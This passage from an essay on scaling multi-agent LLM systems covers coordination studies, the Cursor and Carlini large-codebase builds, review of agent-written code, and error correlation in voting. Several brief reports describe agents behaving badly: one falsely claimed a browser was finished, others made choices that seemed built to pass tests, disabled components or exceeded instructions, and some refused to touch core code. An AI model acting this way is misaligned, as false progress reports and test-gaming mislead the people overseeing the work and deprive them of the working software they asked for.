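*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared arrangements on a wider range of work. The study tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. The arrangements were a single agent, independent agents, a managed team, a flat team whose members debated, and a hybrid, where a manager's workers could also talk to one another. The teams normally had three agents, plus any manager, and every arrangement got the same total token budget.

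| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Researching companies | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching for facts | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

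The managed team's score on Finance Agent was 80.8 percent higher than the single agent's. On PlanCraft, every multi-agent arrangement lost, by between 39 and 70 percent. Averaged over all six benchmarks and all four multi-agent arrangements, adding agents changed the score by −0.3 percent. (The software and command-line results are rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.)

The agents' logs help explain the difference. To research a merger, one agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the blocks into place and craft the wall, in that order. A managed team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check the inventory, which all of them could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

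The budget was also very small, about 4,800 tokens per trial. OpenAI's agents wrote ten times that many tokens for every message they sent during the Navier–Stokes run. PlanCraft shows that splitting a small budget can ruin performance on a task whose steps must be done in order, but it doesn't show that a team with plenty of tokens would do as badly.

Communication grew faster than team size. Kim and colleagues estimate that total turns, each made up of some reasoning and a response, grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. They based this estimate on averages for a few small teams, and the largest team they tested had nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents.

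### How errors spread

The arrangements also differed in how well they contained errors. Kim and colleagues estimated from the logs how much extra work came from errors that agents passed on. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 4.4 for managed teams, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for debating teams and 17.2 for independent agents.

Independent agents failed 63 percent of tasks overall, compared with 53 percent for single agents and 54 percent for managed teams, so the estimated factor of 17 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The factor also did not predict scores once the analysis accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

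Independent agents did badly here because the software joined their answers together without comparing them or choosing among them, so one agent's mistake could go straight into the result. Best-of-N with a good verifier would discard many of those mistakes. A manager can also catch some. Agents lost track of an earlier fact at a rate of 8.3 percent in managed teams and 24.1 percent when they worked independently.

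### Do stronger agents gain less?

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help little once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of a benchmark's tasks. One reason is that a high score leaves less room for improvement. Three newer models, held back to check the result, fit this pattern on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 percent in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48.

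The statistical evidence that teams gain less when the single agent is better is weaker than the paper suggests. The effect is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not when the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The less surprising finding, that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher, remains significant in the stricter analysis.

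A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents scored about 35 percent on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but a managed team scored much higher on Finance Agent and lower on Terminal-Bench. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations. For the three newer models, however, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid would do best.

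### When discussion makes answers worse

Coordination can make agents less accurate as well as slower. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, without dividing the work. One to eight agents running the same model discussed a question for three rounds, speaking in turn and reading everything said so far. The first agent then gave the group's answer.

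In this set-up, the total amount of reading grows with the square of the team size. Over three rounds, two agents write six messages and read earlier messages 15 times in total, while eight agents write 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times.

The researchers report that if the model is capable enough, accuracy rises with team size and then falls. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered 60.8 percent of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.5 percent with four and 64.7 percent with eight. In this test they padded every conversation to the same length with meaningless text, so longer conversations alone can't explain the fall.

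In other cases, scores only fell as agents were added. Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.8 percent in formal logic with one agent and 25.5 percent with eight, and the smaller models generally got worse with every increase in team size. Li, Gu and colleagues apply their rule only where at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent, which excludes many of these cases. The evidence is also limited, because each subject had only 17 questions and the models date from 2024.

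In one failure, three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 solved an equation, a task one agent could do by trying all five. The first two attempts correctly found that 0 works and 1 does not. Then an agent tested 2 in the wrong equation, and none of the agents noticed. They never tried 3 or 4, so they missed the second solution, 4.

### Agreeing on a plan and following it

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures like these into 14 types in three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as unclear instructions or roles. Others arise between agents, such as when one withholds or ignores information. The rest involve checking, such as when a team stops too early or accepts a wrong result.

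Many of these failures have little to do with the number of agents, because a single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a check. The models they studied included GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the classification is more useful as a list of failures to look for than as a guide to how often current agents fail. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents work for different people and hold private information.

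Newer models still have trouble coordinating. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate changes to make to the same program. For example, one change might make a list's sort order ignore capitalization, while the other adds an option to sort in descending order. Both changes affect the same line. Each agent can make its own change correctly and still produce code that doesn't work with the other's.

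The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were:

| Arrangement | Changes that conflict | Changes that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent makes both changes | 62% | 86% |
| One agent finishes before the other starts | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, with the best message system | 32% | 77% |

In 58 percent of the failed parallel runs with conflicting changes, both halves passed their own tests. The agents' messages usually dealt with the right problem, and many conversations reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before they began editing. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

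Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that would clash, so their results don't measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary work. But Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, found a similar problem on more than 600 tasks in which the agents knew they were teammates. The agents' success rate was on average 30 percent lower than when one agent did both jobs. Cursor ran into coordination failures in much larger projects.

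### Finding a better way to divide the job

The serial share, which Amdahl's law takes as given, depends on the plan as well as the goal. If the agents writing the converter could settle the design in six minutes instead of an hour, the serial share would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and 100 agents would be about 50 times as fast as one agent, instead of nine times as fast.

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) directly measures the effect of dividing the work better. Its system, Co-Coder, keeps closely connected pieces of code together when it divides a programming project. On one set of projects, Co-Coder passed an average of 34.1 percent of tests, compared with 20.1 percent for a single agent and 23.3 percent when the work was divided file by file. It also took less than half as long as the single agent and cost 35 percent less.

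On another benchmark, the file-by-file division took as long as one agent and cost 44 percent more, because the agents wrote parts that did not fit together and had to redo them. This is good evidence that how well work is divided matters, though it tests only different ways to split a program whose files are already fixed. Nobody has measured how often a completely different route to a goal would be easier to divide. Some goals have no such route, because an agent can't use the result of an experiment before the experiment has finished.

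People with more agents may also take on bigger jobs. Suppose design takes an hour regardless of the job's size, and 100 agents then work in parallel for nine hours. A single agent would need 901 hours for the same job, so the team is about 90 times as fast. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about processors in 1988. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing it on agents but have not done so.

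### Shorter contexts and better teamwork

Dividing work might also help each agent do its part better. Lin argued for Cursor's swarms on the grounds that an agent with one narrow job has less to keep in its context. This benefit did not appear in the experiment with two program changes, where two agents working one after the other, each with only one request, did no better than a single agent with both. Those jobs were small enough for one agent to handle, so larger projects might give a different result.

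The restarts by Tan and colleagues are better evidence that a shorter history helps. But the restarts also helped a single agent, so the benefit doesn't require running several agents at once.

OpenAI replies that training can reduce the overhead of coordination. Agents could clearly improve by reading their messages before editing and by not congratulating one another when they have nothing to do. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports that a shared workspace alone did not give coding agents a shared plan, and that explicit coordination tools helped more. Training might teach agents to use such tools well, or to manage without them.

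None of the experiments above tests whether training agents to work together lowers the cost of coordination. Kim and colleagues kept the models unchanged, and Mediratta and colleagues mention training only as a possible use for their tasks. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model with and without its cooperative training. Running both versions on tasks like Mediratta's would show how much of the coordination cost the training removes.

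## Large programs built by many coding agents

Most jobs in those coordination experiments were small enough for one agent to finish quickly. In 2026 Cursor and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published accounts of three much larger jobs: building a web browser, a C compiler and a database engine. Human teams typically spend months or years on such programs.

### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the browser, started it in November 2025 as a side project with a single agent. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser and then repeatedly told it to keep going. The agent lost track of what it was doing, got stuck on complicated details and said it had finished when it was far from done. OpenAI's newer models did better, producing a simple browser without support for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages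 interactive, but Lin judged that one agent would take far too long to build a complete one. So Cursor added agents mainly for speed, hoping that ten times the computing would produce ten times the useful output.

Cursor's first team consisted of equal agents that used a shared file to record who was doing what. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file so that no other agent could change it, add its entry and release the lock. Agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or edited the file without one. Even when the locks worked, the agents had to wait for one another to use the file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks and instead rejected an entry if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks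 and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the difficult parts.

Cursor next separated the roles. A planner broke the work into tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to start another. This solved most of the coordination problems, but each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished. Cursor then tried removing the judge and giving planning and management to one agent. With so many roles at once, that agent paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early. In the final design, a main planner hands parts of the project to sub-planners, which can divide their parts further. Workers report only to the planner that set their task. Cursor also removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

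This system ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote over a million lines of Rust code. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. Cursor did not give a price for the run and said only that its agents had used trillions of tokens.

The agents had copies of the official web standards, and they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. They could also check their code with the Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of faulty program. But Cursor deliberately let them save changes that did not compile. When it had required error-free changes, a single typo could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote one another's work. When errors were allowed, Lin says, the error rate stayed small and steady, and one agent could regularly clean up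 a copy for release.

The steady error rate soon caused problems for outsiders because no clean copy of the code existed. Two days after the announcement, the developer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that an attempt to build the browser had produced 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 changes had a version that compiled cleanly. Cursor then added build instructions, which Willison used to get a working browser window, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Pages were legible, but Google's home page had a huge plus icon near the search button, and a closing quotation mark appeared several times on Willison's blog.

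JavaScript did not work, because an agent had switched off the unfinished engine. Agents had also used existing libraries for some parts that Lin wanted them to write themselves, including page layout. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works". In July Lin wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

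The same sceptical developer then built a browser by guiding a single Codex agent for three days. The browser had 20,000 lines and used no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed a blog almost perfectly apart from a missing image. A basic browser therefore did not require 2,000 agents or a million lines, but this isn't a controlled comparison. The swarm attempted more, including its own JavaScript engine, and worked unattended, while a talented engineer directed the single agent throughout.

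### Carlini's C compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the language C. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust, could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor. It passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" for GCC, a widely used free compiler.

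The team had no manager. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. Locks had failed for Cursor's equal agents, which had to queue for one file. Carlini's locks each covered one task, so agents with different tasks did not have to wait for one another. A few agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

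At first the work was easy to divide, because hundreds of tests failed for different reasons and each agent could take a different one. Then the agents turned to the Linux kernel, a single enormous program that either starts or doesn't. They all ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the agent could move some of that share to GCC and try again. If one of 64 files is miscompiled, an agent that halves the group each time finds it in six rounds. Each agent started with different files, so they found different faults and could fix them in parallel. Some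 faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Carlini kept the same model and the same number of agents. The improvement came from the reference compiler, which turned a single pass-or-fail test into many smaller ones.

Near the end, new features and fixes often broke old ones. Carlini does not name a single cause, but the set-up made such damage easy to miss. Each session started with no memory of why earlier agents had written the code as they did, and the parts of a compiler depend closely on one another. Agents could also save time by running only a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. If a change breaks five tests in a large suite, a 1 percent sample includes at least one of them only about 5 percent of the time, and a 10 percent sample about 41 percent. Different agents ran different samples, so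 another agent would probably find the failure later but not know which change had caused it.

Carlini added automatic checks to stop changes that broke existing code, which helped. But attempts to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses still frequently broke something else, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits. The compiler produced slower programs than GCC did, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Its tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy. It also needed GCC for a small piece of Linux's start-up code on ordinary PC processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.

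Other people found faults that the test suites had missed. Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from the computer scientist John Regehr's research group, generate random C programs to test compilers. In early tests, the new compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) reduced failing programs to a few lines each and asked Codex to fix the faults, with the compilers GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 new programs from each tool. With 95 percent confidence, its error rate on each kind of program is below about 0.0015 percent.

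Regehr compares the 11 faults to mistakes by someone who had not read the C standard carefully. The faults remained after 16 agents had worked for two weeks, and a person then removed them using a better test and another AI agent. More agents working from the original tests might never have noticed them.

Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, reviewed the code for signs of how the agents had worked. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a competent textbook design whose basic structure was almost complete in the first major change. He also found choices that seemed designed to pass tests, and expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. Regehr's results, published two weeks later, suggest that Lattner was too pessimistic about correctness, at least for the parts of C that the two tools cover. They don't show whether the code is well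 designed, and Regehr did not try to judge the quality of Codex's fixes beyond noting that they seemed to work.

### Cursor's SQLite rebuild

Cursor announced on 20 July that it had returned to a job the browser swarm had struggled with, rebuilding the database engine SQLite in Rust (*Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, 2026). The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its code, its tests, the finished program or the internet. Cursor graded their work with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and never told them the suite existed. Cursor's staff also read the code and the runs afterwards to look for cheating.

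Cursor ran its old and new swarms with the same four combinations of models and the same time limit. After four hours the new swarm scored between 73 and 85 percent, and the old one between 11 and 77 percent. The new swarm was ahead in every combination, and all four of its runs later passed the entire suite. Lin warns against relying much on scores at a particular moment, because some agents laid broad foundations first, so their scores stayed low for hours and then jumped.

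The difference was clearest when xAI's Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding. Cursor had to pause the old swarm within two hours, while the new one ran for the full four hours and reached 80 percent.

| Grok 4.5 run | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most disputed file | 7,771 | 47 |
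| Separate software packages | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm did a great deal of work but made little progress. Its agents wrote three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries, and 1,173 of them changed the same file. Even the old runs that eventually did well produced bloated programs. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of engine code while the new one wrote 9,908.

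Cursor had repaired several kinds of coordination failure:

| What went wrong | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|
| Two planners designed the same thing in different ways | Planners make design decisions themselves and must not leave the same question to two parts of the team |
| Planners who disagreed kept undoing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles contradictory ones |
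| Workers overwrote a colleague's change or abandoned their own | A neutral agent merges the two |
| Popular files grew too large to work with | Workers flag the file, and the system blocks changes until another agent has split it up |
| Agents refused to touch core code, even when it had to change | They may change it if they leave a comment explaining why, which other agents find when their own parts stop compiling |

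Cursor also added several kinds of reviewer and a guide that agents write for their successors. Because it made all these changes together, it's not possible to tell from the test which ones mattered most. It also built a new version-control system that can handle about 1,000 code changes a second, whereas the browser swarm had peaked at about 1,000 an hour. But the successful Grok run saved only about 1,000 code changes in two hours, so lack of speed was not why the old swarm failed, at least on this job.

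The cost depended heavily on the models. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the run cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Lin concludes that few decisions in a large project need the strongest model, and that cheaper models can follow a sufficiently detailed plan. Fable 5, a better planner, cost slightly less than Opus for planning, but its workers used several times as many tokens, and the run cost substantially more overall.

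*Cursor Agent Swarms*, an outside commentary, points out that Cursor was testing its own product and that the case for cheap workers favours Composer. The swarm also does not suit every model. Cursor wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but its agents went out of control in ways the other models' agents did not, and Cursor did not have time to adjust the instructions for it.

### Model, coordination or number of agents

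These projects ranged from a rough browser in January 2026 to a database engine in July that passed every test. The models, the organisation, the size of the team and the program all changed from one project to the next, so the better result in July may not mean that large teams improved.

The projects offer some evidence about the effects of models and coordination. Carlini had also tried building the compiler with earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. This suggests that better models caused the improvement, though Carlini does not say how much the harness also changed between attempts. In the SQLite test, the models stayed the same, so the large improvement must have come from the new swarm's software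 and instructions or from chance differences between runs.

None of the three projects isolates the effect of the number of agents. Cursor did not vary the size of the swarm while keeping everything else fixed. Anthropic compared one agent with three on ProgramBench, where the main gain was speed. For a project as large as SQLite, the missing experiment would run the new swarm with the same model and the same total number of tokens, but with 1, 10 or 100 agents working at once. That would also test Lin's suspicion that swarms gain more from short contexts than from working in parallel.

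The closest thing to a test of whether adding agents helps came when Carlini's sixteen agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. They did no better than one agent until they had separate faults to work on. Cursor's twenty equal-status agents were instead slowed by waiting for a shared file, and most of the extra agents again added nothing.

All three projects also had unusually good descriptions of what to build. Web standards, the C language and SQLite's manual had already settled thousands of design questions. The compiler and the database had very strong test suites, while the browser's screenshots were a weaker check. The SQLite result is particularly impressive because the agents could not see the test suite and had to pass it by following the manual. But the models had probably seen some of the original programs in training. Lattner thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC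 and LLVM into Rust, even though the agents had no internet access.

Most new software has neither an 835-page manual nor millions of ready-made tests. A company that wants a new product must first decide what the product should do.

### The need for a clear specification

Lin blames many of the browser's faults on the instructions given to the agents. When Cursor told them to implement the web standards, they spent time on features that few pages use. Cursor had not told them that the browser must be reasonably fast, so they neglected speed until it added explicit instructions and time limits. Lin also blames the specification for the first version's structure, which could not grow into a full browser.

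Such mistakes waste more work when the team is large. If one agent misunderstands an instruction, a person can correct it after an hour. Lin told Willison that people could stop the browser swarm during a run but not redirect it. By the time someone stopped it, hundreds of agents might have built on the same misunderstanding.

The specification was only partly to blame. Some of these failures show poor judgement by the agents, which the people writing the instructions then had to make up for. Human engineers would know without being told that a browser has to be fast, and they would ask if they were unsure which features came first. After the SQLite experiment, Lin wrote that the scarce thing in software would be "the right description of intent." If so, adding agents will not help much with that scarcity unless the agents also get better at working out what people want.

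### When nobody has read the code

Carlini, who once worked as a penetration tester looking for security holes in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never verified themselves. Large teams of agents make this more likely because they write code faster than people can read it. In another Cursor experiment, agents spent over three weeks replacing the library behind the company's user interface, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The changes passed Cursor's early automatic checks, but Lin said they still needed careful review. An engineer reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about 17 working weeks for the added lines alone.

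Human review limits the gain from adding agents, much as the serial part of a program limits speedup in Amdahl's law. Suppose an agent produces a change every two hours and a person needs half an hour to check it. One person can keep up with four agents, but with 16, either most of the agents wait or three-quarters of their changes go unread. The engineer Osmani says in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that systems often get around this limit by quietly lowering the reviewer's standards. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, he reports getting more usable work from three well-reviewed agents than from six half-supervised ones.

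Companies describe the same problem on a larger scale. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that people who use many agents run short of capacity to manage, plan and review. In a second-hand account in R&D World, the chief information officer of a very large insurance company said that its weekly output had risen from about 150,000 to 800,000 lines of code and that "Code review is breaking". These are anecdotes, and sellers of AI tools have an interest in some of them, but they are plausible because more than five times as much code takes much more work to review.

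*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that agents had submitted to popular public software projects. Its counts imply that about 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from other agents, and 16 percent had at least one human reviewer. The share that people checked is probably higher, because some maintainers may have looked at changes without leaving a comment.

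*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that sometimes skip review accepted 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without it, along with 41 percent of changes that reorganised code and 25 percent of bug fixes. For human authors, the rates were 8 to 14 percent, depending on the type of change. People checked agents' tests least, even though agent teams depend on good tests more than on anything else. The share of agents' changes that went unreviewed fell steadily during the study.

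It is less clear how much harm the unread code does. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 repositories and concluded that they carried hidden maintenance costs. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the quality problems in those changes as persistent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a comparison with human code that had more mixed results. Programmers changed agents' code less often than human code, but when they did, they were more often correcting a fault than adapting the code to a new purpose. They may have changed agents' code less often because it needed less work overall, or because they avoided working on it.

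These studies mostly cover ordinary coding agents, not large teams of them, and none measures whether a program becomes harder to maintain as more agents work on it at once. Even without that evidence, some open-source projects have adopted new policies on AI-written changes. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these policies generally still allow such changes but require the author to disclose them and a person to take responsibility for them.

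### Agents as reviewers

If people can't read all the code, agents could review it for them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are now good enough to make human review redundant. On this view, requiring people to review agents' code only appears to make it safer, because the reviewers become the next bottleneck and can't give each change proper attention.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that grew from three engineers to seven and in five months produced a program of about a million lines without writing any of them by hand. Agents reviewed nearly all the changes, and review by the engineers was optional. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product, which is better evidence than a demonstration that nobody relies on.

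The engineers still chose the work, turned users' complaints into requirements and checked the results. Agents copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It later wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents check regularly for violations. Lopopolo says that most of the resulting repairs take a person less than a minute to review, but that nobody yet knows whether such a program will stay coherent over several years.

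Evidence from public projects is less favourable to agent reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6 percent of agents' suggestions and 56.5 percent of people's. The agents' suggestions also made the code longer and more complex when programmers adopted them. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45 percent of changes reviewed only by agents and 68 percent of those reviewed only by people. Maintainers may give human attention to the changes they already expect to accept, so this gap doesn't prove that agents review badly. However, among 98 rejected changes that only agents had reviewed, most reviews were largely noise.

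*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) summarises a much larger study of 1.02 million reviewed changes from 207 projects. Agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions in some projects, but not with better reviews. Newer models may do better. A team that designs its software around agents, as OpenAI did, can also give them information and rules that a public project lacks.

Undirected agent reviewers can also use up human attention. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes agents that searched for faults in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. Without direction, they mostly reported obvious crashes, which were easy to find and rarely serious, and the fixes threatened to take up all of the engineers' reviewing time. The agents were much more useful when the engineers directed them to look for calculations that silently gave wrong numbers, where their patience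 in checking every case gave them an advantage over people.

In the SQLite project, Cursor used several kinds of reviewer. Some saw everything the worker had done, some saw only its result, and others saw only the program as a whole. Cursor also varied the models. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything but that combining them worked well, and that reviewing cost much less than writing the code. Cursor did not run the new swarm without these reviewers, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

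## Which errors voting removes, and which all copies share

A reviewer is useful only when it notices something the author missed, and another copy of the same model may well miss the same thing. Voting has the same weakness. When no test can score the agents' answers, a harness can take the most common one, which removes nearly all of a model's mistakes or none, depending on whether the copies make different mistakes or the same ones.

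### When a majority beats its members

Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and one agent's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Three agents produce a correct majority if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6 percent) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent), which adds up to about 65 percent. Larger groups do better:

| Each agent's chance of being right | 3 agents | 11 agents | 101 agents |
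|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so agents that are usually wrong do worse together than alone. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about human voters in 1785.

If a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. A model might solve a sum in 30 percent of attempts and otherwise give one of dozens of different wrong numbers. With enough copies, the right number will nearly always get the most votes.

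The reasoning so far applies to a single question, but a benchmark score is an average over many. Two models can both score 60 percent, one by having a 60 percent chance on every question and the other by always getting the same 60 percent of questions right and the rest wrong. If 101 copies of each model vote, the first model's score rises to 98 percent and the second's stays at 60. Real models fall somewhere in between. This helps explain why Bradley Brown and colleagues gained so little from voting when they went from 100 attempts at each maths problem to 10,000. After 100 attempts it was usually clear which answer the model favoured, so the other 9,900 rarely changed the result.

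### Why a hundred copies can count as three

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one agent's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely, and 1 if all the agents fail on exactly the same questions. The average of N independent votes, each right with probability p, has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, so it becomes steadier as N grows. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because each vote partly repeats the other N − 1. The effective number of agents is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

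effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between agents' errors is 0.3, 100 agents count as about 3.3 independent ones. Even 10,000 agents count as about 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula is identical to Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the serial share of the work. If 101 agents are each right 60 percent of the time and ρ is 0.3, their majority is right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if their errors were independent.

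This limit on voting does not apply to best-of-N with a reliable verifier, which needs only one correct attempt even if all the others share a mistake.

### A million steps without an error

The best case for voting comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution themselves could solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

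Meyerson and colleagues used fresh copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without tools, to work out each move. Each copy received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and replied with the next move and the new position. Copies kept answering until one answer led every other by three votes.

If a copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

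1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose a copy gets one move in 1,000 wrong, which is roughly how often this model did when its replies were short. The formula then gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

The system made every move correctly. Voting was also cheap, because nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move.

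The calculation assumes that copies err independently. If most copies got one of the million moves wrong in the same way, that move would ruin the run, and extra votes would make the failure more certain. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. At one error in 1,000, each pass would contain about ten errors. If half came from fixed quirks of the model, about five moves should have failed in both passes.

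Some errors overlapped in the full run, where the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. The researchers reduced this overlap by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs of confusion. Even so, move 10,241 needed 18 votes, though the right answer was still the most common. Each position lists the disks on a peg from bottom to top, so the last number is the top disk. In the two wrong replies to this move that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated the first number as the top disk.

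The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Its steps are tiny, copies that agree give identical replies, and the prompt contains the strategy, so the agents didn't have to work one out. Few software projects break into steps that each have one exact answer. In a smaller test, agents also voted on how to split up multiplication problems. They solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers.

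Meyerson and colleagues' claim that no single-agent system can achieve this result holds for a model that must write out every move, but an agent with tools could write a short program that prints the whole solution. They accept this and say they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps. Only about three copies had to work at once, because each move depends on the position after the previous one. The result therefore supports using short contexts and repeated checks much more than running thousands of agents in parallel.

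### How much copies agree

Most questions people give agents are less uniform than moves in a puzzle. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures how quickly copies become redundant as a group grows. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that each person pulls a rope less hard in a group than alone.

Their law lets the correlation change with the size of the group. They write it as cN^(−β), which turns the formula for the effective number into:

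effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

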